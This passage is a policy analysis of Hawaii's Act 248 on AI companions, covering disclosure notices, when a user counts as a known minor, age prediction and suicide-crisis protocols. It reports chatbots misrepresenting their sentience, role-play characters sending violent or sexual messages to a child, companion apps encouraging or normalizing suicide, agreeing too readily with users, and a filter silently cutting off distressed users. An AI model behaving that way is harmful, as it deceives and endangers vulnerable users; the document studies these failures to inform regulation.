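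An experiment with adolescents comes closer to the users the Act is meant to protect. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 children aged 11 to 15, and their parents, two conversations about a student whose ideas had been ignored by classmates. In one, the chatbot was warm and personal, with lines such as "I've got your back". In the other, it gave similar advice in an informational tone and acknowledged that AI has no feelings. The children rated both chatbots on five-point scales.

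| Children's rating | Warm, personal style | Informational style |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 (difference not statistically significant) |

Style had a large effect on closeness, accounting for about 25% of the variation in those ratings by the study's measure, compared with 2% to 4% for human-likeness, trust and liking. Two-thirds of the children who stated a preference chose the warm chatbot and 14% chose the informational one. On average, those who preferred the warm chatbot had poorer family relationships and more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the informational one.

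The experiment is better evidence for changing how a companion talks than for putting a label above it. The children read transcripts instead of chatting, and both transcripts labeled the speaker as AI, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a notice. The two chatbots differed mostly in tone, and the informational one mentioned its lack of feelings only once. The warm chatbot scored well above the middle of the scale for closeness even though the children knew that it was AI.

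Evidence from real conversations is consistent with this. In the field experiment on session length, giving the chatbot a "relational" persona increased total time in sessions by about 11%. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest of the conversation lasted over 50% longer on average than after other messages. It lasted more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. The chat-log findings are correlations, and people who are already absorbed may prompt such messages. Still, what a companion says can undermine the disclaimer displayed above it. If a companion tells a 13-year-old that it is real and to ignore the banner, an enforcer could argue that the operator has not "clearly" disclosed anything.

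People may also stop noticing a notice that never changes. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) compared disclaimers on AI-generated information with disclaimers on financial and medical information. Participants rated their influence almost identically, at 3.24, 3.27 and 3.23, and responses to the AI disclaimers showed signs of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring text that is always on the screen. One participant became more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. These disclaimers warned about errors rather than telling users that they were talking to a machine, but users could come to ignore a persistent notice of either kind.

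### Could reminders do harm?

Reminders could make matters worse, according to a February 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University. The paper, which UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes, starts from the finding that people who are attached to a chatbot already know it isn't human. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' own accounts, also found people who valued these conversations emotionally despite knowing they were artificial.

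They then argue that knowing that a chatbot is a machine can strengthen the attachment. People confide in a chatbot because they expect that software won't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding makes people feel closer. A reminder that the listener is a machine could encourage more confiding. Each reminder may also make someone feel lonelier if they feel that the chatbot is their only support. In an interview for *How to signal chatbots aren't human — without emotional harm* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo added that the most vulnerable users might think of suicide as a way to "join" the chatbot. A young person who died by suicide had expressed that wish in a final message.

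The point about knowledge is well supported, and it is a serious problem for any law that relies on reminders to prevent attachment. The claims about harm are more speculative. Finding that people confide in chatbots because they are not human does not show that an hourly reminder makes them confide more. The final message shows that a user can wish to join a chatbot, but not that a reminder causes that wish. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo themselves call for research on the wording and timing of reminders, not for an end to them.

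Other researchers favor telling users more. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who disclosed more to chatbots they used for companionship had lower well-being, and recommended telling users explicitly that a chatbot is not a person, has no feelings and cannot replace human care. The recommendation is based on survey associations, which don't show that such a statement would help.

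Hawaii's required wording is fairly mild. An operator has to disclose that the companion is AI and not human, but doesn't have to add that it cannot feel, as New York's law requires. The timing is a bigger concern, because the Act has no exception that lets an operator delay the hourly reminder while a minor is describing thoughts of suicide. A message suggesting a break could then seem like a rejection. The operator could at least combine the reminder with the crisis referral that the Act separately requires, and word it as encouragement to contact a person.

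### Do break reminders work?

TikTok's default prompt for teenagers after 60 minutes of use a day is the closest match to the hourly rule. According to internal documents described in OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024), average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The company measured the tool's success by whether it improved public trust through media coverage. The prompt was close to useless, though a company more interested in reducing use might have designed a better one.

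A small trial suggests what that design might look like. Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, randomly assigned 70 adult iPhone users to an app called Wellspent or to no intervention. Wellspent's users chose their own time limits, the tone of the reminders and an activity to do instead. When they went over a limit, a message filled the screen until they dismissed it. Their daily use of their most problematic app fell by about 29 minutes relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 16 to 43). But the trial's main measure, a scale of problematic social media use, did not change significantly.

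These participants had volunteered for the trial, it lasted only three weeks, and at least one researcher was affiliated with Wellspent's maker. Even so, the contrast with TikTok fits the idea that prompts work better for people who want to cut down and have set the limit themselves. Some teenagers do want to cut down. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* describes an analysis of more than 300 Reddit posts in which users who said they were 13 to 17 discussed their dependence on the companion service Character.AI, including their struggles to quit.

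*Active nudging towards digital well-being* tested a nudge of this kind and found no significant reduction in phone use. With only eight people in the intervention group and nine in the control group, it could have missed any effect that wasn't very large.

Gambling companies have used timed interruptions for longer. Norway's state gambling operator stops play after an hour. In *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 21,129 of its customers to breaks of 90 seconds, 5 minutes or 15 minutes. People given the 15-minute break stayed away for disproportionately longer afterwards, but how much people bet once they returned didn't differ between break lengths. The study had no group without a break, so it can't show whether a short break is better than none. Hawaii's rule is weaker than any of these breaks,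 because a minor can dismiss the reminder and keep typing.

Pop-up messages that don't stop play have had mixed results in gambling. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* reviewed nine studies of generic messages. Several found no effect, and in one study some messages were associated with more gambling. In *Impact of Warning Pop-Up Messages on the Gambling Behavior, Craving, and Cognitions*, a trial with online gamblers, 53.6% of participants said the messages disturbed them, and many associated them with pop-up advertisements. Teenagers will probably react the same way to a reminder that looks like an advertisement.

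### Choosing between the two forms

The persistent disclaimer is the better choice for a company that mainly wants to avoid violations. The company doesn't have to determine what counts as a session, can't send a reminder late, and won't interrupt a minor in distress. A parent or investigator can check the disclaimer by opening the app, whereas checking timed notices means waiting an hour or asking for the operator's logs. I expect most products with a screen to use the disclaimer. If they do, the legislature's choice between one-hour and three-hour reminders will affect few minors.

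The persistent disclaimer probably protects minors less than timed notices do. Most users already know what it says, they may soon stop noticing it, and it does not suggest ending the conversation. Timed notices at least interrupt the user, though TikTok's results suggest that a generic hourly prompt will not shorten conversations much.

An operator can do better by both keeping a persistent disclaimer on the screen and offering full-screen break reminders at an interval that the teenager or a parent chooses. Because the disclaimer alone satisfies the Act, the operator can word the reminders as it likes, test which ones work, and hold one back when a minor is in crisis.

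## Deciding when a user counts as a known minor

Act 248's extra duties toward minors apply only if the operator knows, or is reasonably certain, that a user is under 18. A 12-year-old the operator mistakes for an adult gets only the protections adults get. Operators therefore need to know how much evidence of a user's age is enough to trigger these duties.

The Act words the test in two ways, but an operator can treat them as one. In the text that the Hawaii State Legislature passed, the notice rules apply to an operator with "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty", while the other protections for minors apply to one that "knows or has reasonable certainty". If "knows" were read more loosely, to include facts a company should have discovered, the words "or has reasonable certainty" would add almost nothing. The difference also looks accidental, because the notice rule in the last House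 draft, the Hawaii State Legislature's *SB3001 HD3* (2026), already had "actual knowledge" and the final text kept it.

### What "reasonable certainty" means

The Act doesn't define reasonable certainty, so it helps to compare it with other standards that lawmakers use. A useful test case is a user who gave an adult birth date at sign-up but writes about seventh-grade homework every night, in chats that nobody at the company has read.

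| Standard | What the state would have to show | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The operator knew that the user was a minor | Probably not met |
| Reasonable certainty (Act 248) | The operator knew, or was reasonably certain | Arguable |
| Wilful disregard | The operator had strong signs and chose to ignore them | Met only if the company avoided looking on purpose |
| Should have known | A reasonable company would have realized | Probably met |

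"Reasonable certainty" must cover more than actual knowledge, or the legislature would have had no reason to include it. An operator can therefore be reasonably certain that a user is a minor by inferring it from other evidence, without a birth date or a direct statement of age. But certainty is more than suspicion, and the operator must actually be certain. The wording doesn't cover an operator that would have become certain only if it had investigated further.

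On the most sensible reading, a user counts as a known minor if a reasonable company would conclude that from the information the operator already holds. The operator would not have to investigate its users, but it could not ignore its own records. Companies will probably argue for a narrower reading, on which nobody can be certain of a fact in a chat log that nobody has read.

The legislature's finding against the mandatory collection of identity documents supports the reading that an operator can reach reasonable certainty from its own records. If reasonable certainty required proof as strong as a passport, most operators could reach it only by collecting the documents that the legislature didn't want them to have. So an operator can't defend itself by saying that it never saw the user's ID. The finding also makes it hard for the state to argue that an operator should have demanded one.

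The finding is a statement of policy, not one of the Act's rules, and it concerns only *mandatory* collection. It doesn't stop a company from choosing to check ages or from using data it collected for another purpose.

An operator that deliberately avoids learning its users' ages is a harder case, because the Act doesn't mention wilful disregard. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge anyway. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court did so where a company believed there was a high probability that a fact was true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A Hawaii court could apply that rule to a company that switched off its age checks after the checks began to identify children, though the rule would be harder to apply to a company that never built age checks.

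### Where the evidence comes from

**A stated birth date.** If a user enters a birth date that makes them 15, the operator has actual knowledge for practical purposes. A birth date that makes them 30 is much weaker evidence, because children know to enter an adult age to get access. In *Modern Chatbots Explained*, a presentation to state senators, Lai (2026), an educational technologist at a Honolulu girls' school, warned that children can get around age checks and that stronger methods create privacy and security risks. The Act has no rule that lets an operator rely on a stated adult age when it has better evidence that the user is a minor.

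A remark in chat such as "I'm 12" or "my mom says I can't get a phone until eighth grade" is direct evidence that the user is a minor. The operator might respond that its software processed the message but no employee saw it. That defense is especially weak for an AI companion, because the Act's definition includes remembering users. If the companion has stored the user's age and asks how sixth grade is going, the operator can hardly say that it doesn't have the information. Context still matters, since adults joke, quote other people and play younger characters.

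An email from a parent that identifies the account and gives the child's age is strong evidence that the user is a minor, although some reports will be mistaken or malicious. The Act has no grace period for investigating a report. The safest response is to apply the protections for minors at once and remove them later if the report turns out to be false.

If a school has labeled an account as a sixth grader's, the user is almost certainly a minor. An email address at a school's domain is weaker evidence, because teachers have them too and some high school seniors are 18. One AI pilot in Hawaii's public schools included 7,000 students and over 1,000 staff, according to Department of Education slides filed with Lai's. An operator that treated everyone in such a group as a minor would be wrong about at least one in eight.

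**A signal from a phone or app store.** Apple lets an app ask for a user's age range instead of a birth date, and a parent can control whether a child's device shares it. Google has built a similar signal for Android apps. A range of 13 to 15 on an account that a parent set up is about as good evidence of age as a stated birth date, and probably better. If the child set up the device and lied about their age, the signal will be based on that false age. Act 248 doesn't require operators to request these signals, but an operator that receives one has information about the user's age. The signals will matter more if California's Digital Age Assurance Act takes effect in January 2027 as signed, because it requires app developers to request them and treats developers that receive one as knowing the user's age range.

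This evidence must relate to someone with an account or profile, since the Act doesn't count anyone else as a user. Google asked for that limit in February testimony, published in the Hawaii State Legislature's *SB3001 TESTIMONY CPN LBT 02 10 26* (2026). It said that including guests "isn't workable" because companies could meet the requirements only for people who were logged in. That is a fair point about parental tools, which can't be managed without an account. It's less convincing for a guest who types "I'm 12", since the software can respond to that message without knowing who sent it.

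### A 12-year-old who registered as an adult

The case that did most to start the Hawaii debate involved conflicting evidence about a user's age. At a January 14 briefing, Senator Jarrett Keohokalole showed transcripts of a 12-year-old Hawaii girl's conversations with fictional characters on Character.AI. Her mother had given the transcripts to his office. Civil Beat's *State Lawmakers Want To Protect Hawaiʻi Kids From AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that the girl's parents had told Keohokalole she said she was an adult when she registered.

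The senator was slightly more cautious at the briefing. He said that the app had asked for her age and that "it appears" she had intentionally entered an adult one, according to Civil Beat's transcript, *Senate Standing Committee on Commerce and Consumer Protection* (2026). In the role-play, one of the personas, Bakugo from the anime series *My Hero Academia*, was her boyfriend, gripped her neck and berated her for liking a post of another boy.

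By contrast, Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Legislators consider adding protections for children interacting with AI chatbots* (2026) reported that the girl had told the chatbot she was a child, but that it still sent her violent and sexually suggestive messages.

The conversations predate the Act, but they are a good test of it. At registration, the operator would have had no actual knowledge that the girl was a minor and no reason to be certain of it. On that evidence alone, she would not have been a known minor, and the Act's limits on sexual content for minors would not have protected her.

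The result could change if she told the chatbot "I'm really 12" outside the story. A reasonable company holding that message should have given it more weight than the birth date, because children have an obvious reason to claim to be adults when they sign up, but an adult has little reason to claim to be 12 in the middle of a conversation. After that message, the operator would have had a hard time denying reasonable certainty that she was a minor.

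A statement of age inside the role-play would be more ambiguous. Most of the main characters in *My Hero Academia* are high school students, so an adult fan might well write "I'm 15" as part of the story. The radio report doesn't say how the girl described herself or when, and both would matter. Messages the chatbot sent before she gave her age could not violate a duty that depended on knowing her age.

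An operator can reduce this uncertainty without asking for an ID. It can program the companion to break character when a user mentions being under 18, ask directly how old the user is, and pause romantic role-play until the user answers. A child may lie again, but the operator will at least have responded to the evidence it had.

### How age prediction works

Age-prediction systems estimate a user's age from their behavior, not just the age they state. When OpenAI introduced age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026, the signals it listed included the account's age, the times of day the user is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. If the system is unsure, ChatGPT applies its under-18 settings. An adult misjudged as a minor can have these settings removed by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

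Age predictions have larger consequences at Character.AI, which in November 2025 stopped allowing users under 18 to hold open-ended conversations with its characters. To enforce the ban, it said it would combine its own age model with outside tools, including Persona. Minors have a strong reason to try to fool the system, because they lose the product's main feature if it detects them. Google said in 2025 that it would estimate US users' ages from signals such as their searches and the kinds of YouTube videos they watch.

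None of these companies gave an error rate when it announced its system. Better figures exist for estimating age from a face, which is the usual way to appeal. In a 2024 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the lowest average error on a set of visa photographs was 3.1 years. An error of that size matters little for a 40-year-old, but a system that is off by three years can easily mistake a 16-year-old for a 19-year-old.

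### Is a prediction enough?

Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about many of the people it flags. Suppose minors hold 10% of a companion service's 1,000,000 accounts, and its classifier correctly flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would flag 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a third of the flagged users would be adults.

- Of 100,000 minors, it flags 90,000 and misses 10,000.
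- Of 900,000 adults, it wrongly flags 45,000.
- It flags 135,000 accounts in total, and minors hold 90,000 of them, or about 67%.

One in three flagged accounts belongs to an adult. Adults outnumber minors nine to one, so even a small error rate among adults wrongly flags many of them.

A 67% chance alone is probably not reasonable certainty, because few people would say they were certain of something they expected to be wrong about a third of the time. The usual standard of proof in a civil case, "more likely than not", governs how convincingly the state must prove what the operator knew. It doesn't make a 67% chance reasonable certainty, though the state might argue that it does.

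The 67% is only an average, however. Most classifiers give each account a score, and the company chooses the score at which it flags an account. The table shows illustrative results for three cutoff scores, and the middle row repeats the example above.

| Setting | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors' share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: flags 60% of minors, 0.5% of adults | 60,000 | 40,000 | 4,500 | 93% |
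| Middle: flags 90% of minors, 5% of adults | 90,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 67% |
| Loose: flags 97% of minors, 15% of adults | 97,000 | 3,000 | 135,000 | 42% |

Of the 135,000 accounts flagged at the middle setting, 64,500 would also be flagged at the strict one. Minors hold 93% of those 64,500 accounts but only 43% of the other 70,500. An operator that has these scores can't use the 67% average to claim it was uncertain about every flagged user. For the highest-scoring accounts, the state would have a good argument that the operator was reasonably certain the users were minors. For the rest, the state would need more evidence, such as a user's remark about school.

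Moving from the strict setting to the middle one protects 30,000 more minors and wrongly flags 40,500 more adults. Moving from the middle setting to the loose one protects another 7,000 minors and wrongly flags another 90,000 adults. Wrongly flagged adults may lose access to lawful content or feel pressured to send a selfie to a company they have never heard of. The minors whom a strict setting misses, who may be the ones who write most like adults, get none of the Act's extra protections.

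The reliability of a flag also depends on what share of users are minors. If minors held 30% of the accounts, 89% of those flagged by the same classifier at the middle setting would belong to minors. If they held 2%, only 27% would. To judge how likely a flag is to be correct, an operator needs an estimate of how many of its users are minors, which a vendor's accuracy figure doesn't include.

An operator can use different thresholds for different protections. Nothing in the Act prevents it from protecting users whose age it doubts. It can show everyone the persistent disclaimer, which barely inconveniences adults, and restrict sexual content at a fairly low score. Parental controls call for much stronger evidence, because mistaking an adult for a minor could expose their private conversations to an abusive relative.

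### Can an operator choose not to know?

Youth advocates thought the standard would reward companies for not finding out users' ages. In April 1 testimony, Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance and Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition argued in nearly identical words that an operator that never asked users' ages and ignored the signs in their messages could "plausibly claim" it was never reasonably certain a user was a minor. Tobin added that companies already have technology to estimate age and linked to OpenAI's description of its system.

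The Act doesn't require an operator to ask for a birth date, run a classifier or request a signal from an app store. A company that runs a classifier creates records that the state could use against it, while a competitor that does nothing has no such records. The known-minor standard therefore gives companies a reason not to build tools that would identify children.

The second half is less certain. Tobin and Jaisimha assumed that an operator could claim ignorance whenever a user had not explicitly disclosed their age. That would be true if the standard were actual knowledge alone, but "reasonable certainty" can also rest on inference. If an operator's records contain months of a user's conversations about middle school, a court could find that the operator had enough information to be reasonably certain the user was a minor.

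The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued instead that the bill could push companies to verify ages or collect too much data on users' behavior, according to Transformer. A nervous company might scan every conversation for signs that the user is a child, which is a form of surveillance even without an ID check. But Act 248 doesn't require age verification, and its findings discourage making ID collection compulsory. An operator can also avoid much of the problem by giving every user the protections that barely inconvenience adults.

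The privacy objection was stronger against HB 1782, the failed rival bill, which did require age assurance. CCIA (2026) complained that the bill called for methods "consistent with privacy and data minimization principles" without specifying them. A company could have read that as allowing it to analyze users' behavior or as requiring it to scan their faces. Under Act 248, the advocates' concern is more serious, because a company that does nothing to learn its users' ages has a plausible defense.

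### The amendments that advocates proposed

Advocates offered legislators three ways to close the gap. The first was to lower the standard. In March testimony in the Hawaii State Legislature's *SB3001 SD2 TESTIMONY ECD 03 18 26* (2026), Tobin called certainty "too definitive" and suggested that the protections apply whenever an operator "should reasonably know" that a user is a minor. Tobin and Jaisimha later asked for the fuller phrase "should reasonably know in the course of business". A service popular with children would then have trouble claiming it did not know that a user was a minor. But the amendment would not have specified how much checking was enough, and that uncertainty might lead a cautious company to demand identification.

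Tobin's second option was to add age assurance from HB 1782. The clause he quoted applied to services that presented a material risk of harm to minors, and required "reasonable and proportionate" measures to keep minors out where appropriate. HB 1782 shows that a bill can combine age assurance with a strict knowledge standard. Its disclosure rule, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *HB1782 SD2* (2026), applied to a provider that "knows or has reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor, the same phrase as in Act 248. Unlike Act 248, HB 1782 would have required a provider to first make an effort to find out whether a user was a minor.

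Jaisimha also proposed defining "knows". The definition would have covered everything an operator knew or inferred about a person's age from any source, including:

- the age the user gave for the account;
- an age the user mentioned in any chat that the operator had a right to access or use;
- any age the operator assigned to the user for marketing, advertising or product development.

It also stated that operators would not have to start collecting data that they did not already collect for other purposes.

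This was the best of the three proposals because it dealt with both objections. A company could not have told advertisers that a user was 14 while telling the state that it did not know the user's age, and it would not have had to ask anyone for an ID. In a case like the 12-year-old girl's, a statement that she was a child would have counted even if no employee had read it.

The definition still had gaps. It would also have counted the adult age she entered at registration, and it had no rule for choosing between that age and a conflicting inference. It set no minimum level of confidence, so a weak inference from an advertising system might have counted as knowledge. And a company that drew no inferences about age would have had none to disclose.

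The legislature adopted none of these amendments. To enforce the protections for minors against an operator that doesn't ask about age, the state will have to rely on whatever evidence is in the operator's chat logs, support emails and advertising records.

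## Responding to users who mention suicide or self-harm

Act 248's crisis duties apply to users of all ages, so an operator must meet them even if it doesn't know a user's age. The Hawaii Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) requires the operator to adopt a protocol for its companion's responses to "user prompts regarding suicidal ideation or self-harm". (Suicidal ideation means thinking about suicide, with or without a plan.) The protocol must include reasonable efforts to refer the user to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or crisis text line.

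The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the companion from passing as human while a user is seeking or receiving crisis help for suicide or self-harm.

### How far the duties reach

The word "regarding" is broad enough to cover a message about a friend's suicidal thoughts, and it may also cover a homework question about *Romeo and Juliet*. The Act requires reasonable efforts, not an identical hotline message every time, so the protocol can treat such messages differently from a user's own crisis, and one missed referral is not automatically a violation.

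Adopting a protocol is probably not enough to comply if the companion does not follow it. The Act calls for a protocol "for the AI companion to respond", and a document that never affected the software would not meet that description.

The Act does not directly ban encouraging a user's suicide. Its rule on encouraging violence covers only injury to "another person", and the Act mentions preventing responses that promote suicide only in its list of what operators must report each year. Under the Act, however, a crisis protocol "includes but is not limited to" referrals, so an enforcer could still argue that a protocol that lets a companion encourage suicide is not a genuine one.

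The operator's duty to keep the companion from seeming human probably starts with the user's first message about suicide, not when the user contacts a hotline. The Act defines crisis intervention as "communication intended to provide immediate support or assistance" to someone who mentions suicide or self-harm, and a comforting reply from the companion fits that definition. The operator should therefore try to prevent replies that make the companion seem human, such as "I'm getting in my car now", starting with its response to that first message.

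In its testimony, the State Council on Mental Health, an advisory body, argued for clear disclosure. Its members thought that a young person might start out knowing that a chatbot is a machine but care less about the difference as suicidal thoughts worsen.

### The Garcia and Raine lawsuits

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in federal court in Florida over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character encouraged him to take his own life, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Her claims included negligence and strict liability, which does not require proof of fault.

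*Garcia v. Character Technologies* survived an early free-speech challenge, but no court decided whether the companies were liable. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the judge dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. In October, Character.AI entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy and began looking for a buyer (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

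The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025 in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which is still pending. They allege that ChatGPT advised their son on suicide methods and offered to help draft his suicide note, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It said in a court filing that he had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

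In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated the Raines' case with 11 others against OpenAI, over the Raines' opposition (*Order Re*, 2026). In August, a judge approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By December 1, there were 33 coordinated suits (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

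OpenAI's defense and the Raines' allegations could both be true, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline 100 times and still give dangerous help in other messages. A protocol that only adds referrals would include the one element that Act 248 specifies, but it would not prevent what the Raines describe.

### How well chatbots respond now

The most relevant test for Act 248 compared companion apps with general-purpose assistants. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a language model played one of six suicidal users, from teenagers to an elderly widow. Half of the conversations involved suicidal thoughts without a plan, and half involved explicit planning. Another model, GPT-5.4, flagged harmful behavior in the chatbots' replies.

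| System (120 conversations each) | Conversations with five or more harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The gap was even wider for crisis referrals, the one response that Act 248 specifically requires. The companion apps scored 5.4% and the general-purpose models 82.9%. The results also support covering adults, because the worst combination of user and chatbot paired the elderly widow, who was planning suicide, with the Bully Cheerleader.

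These percentages depend heavily on the scoring. A reply could be flagged for anything from giving instructions for suicide to playing down a problem, and one reply could receive several flags. Six experts reviewed the flag definitions, but the published scores came from a single AI judge. The simulated users were also written for Singapore, and some of their language might have confused the chatbots. Still, the difference in referrals is probably too large for these limits to explain.

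General-purpose models have a different weakness. They often recognize a crisis but don't do enough about it. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout et al., 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which clinicians and crisis counselors had written the user's messages. Three AI judges scored each reply against criteria written for that conversation, and the researchers had checked the judges' scoring against clinicians' ratings. The best model met 88.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation.

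A third study matters most to start-ups that build a companion on another company's model. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent 30 questions about suicide to five models, 100 times each, through both their makers' consumer apps and the application programming interfaces (APIs) that developers use. For the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous to answer, the models gave a direct answer 4.6% of the time in the apps and 24.8% of the time through the APIs.

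So a start-up can't assume that its companion will be as safe as the model supplier's own app. The study used the developer connections (APIs) without added instructions, and Cantor and colleagues expect most products with their own instructions to fall between the two rates.

Older results are mainly useful as history. In *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, Bard, Bing Chat and ChatGPT 3.5 all gave a hotline number, but only Bing mentioned 988, the national crisis line. A later review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, reported that none of 29 commercial chatbot agents met the criteria for an adequate response.

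### A protocol in five steps

Act 248 leaves most of the protocol's content to the operator. Mental Health First Aid, a training program for the public, is a good starting point. It teaches five steps: assess the risk of suicide or harm, listen without judgment, give reassurance and information, encourage professional help, and encourage other support. Liao and colleagues used these steps to classify helpful replies. The program was designed for people helping other people, so the table adapts its advice to software.

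| Step | What Act 248 requires | What good practice adds |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize | A protocol that covers prompts about suicidal ideation or self-harm | Notice hints, and ask directly about suicide |
| Respond | Reasonable measures against seeming human | Listen, take the user seriously and give no details of methods |
| Refer | Reasonable efforts to refer the user to a crisis service | Match the service to the user's needs and suggest a trusted person |
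| Continue or pause | No specific rule | Stop any role-play but keep offering support |
| Escalate | No specific rule beyond referral | Direct a user in immediate danger to emergency services |

#### Recognize the prompt

A filter that looks for words such as "suicide" will miss many users. Chatbots have become much better at responding to explicit statements from simulated teenagers, according to the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, but tests still find serious failures. One test it describes involved a teenage girl who wanted to "join her AI friends in eternity". Companion operators should treat such a remark as a warning sign, because it expresses a wish to die as a wish to be with the AI.

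Role-play makes suicide risk harder to recognize, since a user may be writing a character's lines or describing their own feelings through the character. The companion should step out of the story and ask whether the user is thinking about suicide. In the study by Liao and colleagues, Character.AI's characters fully recognized the risk in 62% to 88% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, depending on the character, but in only 17% to 28% of those about explicit planning. An operator therefore needs to test its characters as well as the model behind them.

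Simulated users can help with this. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test that clinicians and suicide-prevention experts helped design, scores chatbots on their conversations with simulated users. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared the test's scoring with clinicians' ratings, using simulated users who ranged from open to vague about their suicidal thoughts. The Act imposes a separate duty to estimate how much danger a user is in, using evidence-based methods.

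#### Respond without making things worse

A chatbot can recognize a crisis and still give a harmful reply. In the study by Liao and colleagues, Grok 4.3 recognized the risk in 85% of its conversations but had one of the highest rates of harmful behavior. Of the 240 companion-app conversations about a suicide plan, 71% included at least one reply that glorified or normalized suicide, encouraged the next step or gave harmful instructions.

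Cantor and colleagues note that the World Health Organization recommends against describing suicide methods in detail. A companion also needs to drop its character's personality if that personality is cruel, romantic or fatalistic. A suitable first reply might ask about suicide directly and make clear that the companion is a machine: "I'm an AI, but I'm taking this seriously. Are you thinking about killing yourself?"

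#### Refer the user to a crisis service

The Act requires a referral to crisis service providers, so a message that only says "Please seek professional help" is probably not enough. The Act doesn't name a particular service. For users in Hawaii, the obvious choice is 988, which people can call or text at any hour. It works throughout the United States, so an operator can use it without finding out which state the user is in. Hawaii's Department of Health also has its own crisis line, Hawaii CARES.

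Naming a hotline may satisfy the Act but still fall short of what clinicians want. In *DistressBench*, models that fully recognized a crisis missed at least one recommended step for getting help 35.3% of the time. The researchers examined 200 of these conversations and found that the usual problem was incomplete or generic advice. The models named a crisis line or emergency service in 77% of them and offered no route to human help in only 5.5%.

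Operators should also keep the referral visible throughout the conversation. In 21% of the longer conversations among those 200, the model had pointed the user to help earlier but did not do so in its final reply. A button that stays on the screen and opens a call or text to 988 would fix this without making the companion repeat itself.

#### Continue or pause the conversation

Long conversations are a known weak point, though the evidence on them is limited. Models in *DistressBench* averaged 68.5% on conversations with several turns and 74.2% on single exchanges, but the longer conversations may have been harder. *DistressBench* also reports 20 conversations of about 40 turns each with one Gemini model. Of these, 18 contained at least one safety violation, most often the model agreeing too readily with the user. The testers were trying to provoke failures, so ordinary users would probably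 see fewer.

The Raines' suit faulted OpenAI for blocking requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). But blocking can also cut off users in distress. One model in *DistressBench* returned no text in 7.5% of conversations because of a filter. This happened in 34.2% of conversations in which a user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide.

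The better approach is to pause the role-play and refuse dangerous requests, but keep replying. Replies to known minors need careful wording because the Act forbids outputs that discourage them from leaving the conversation. For example, a chatbot could break that rule by saying "Stay here and talk to me," but not by saying "Stay on the line with 988."

#### Escalate if the danger is immediate

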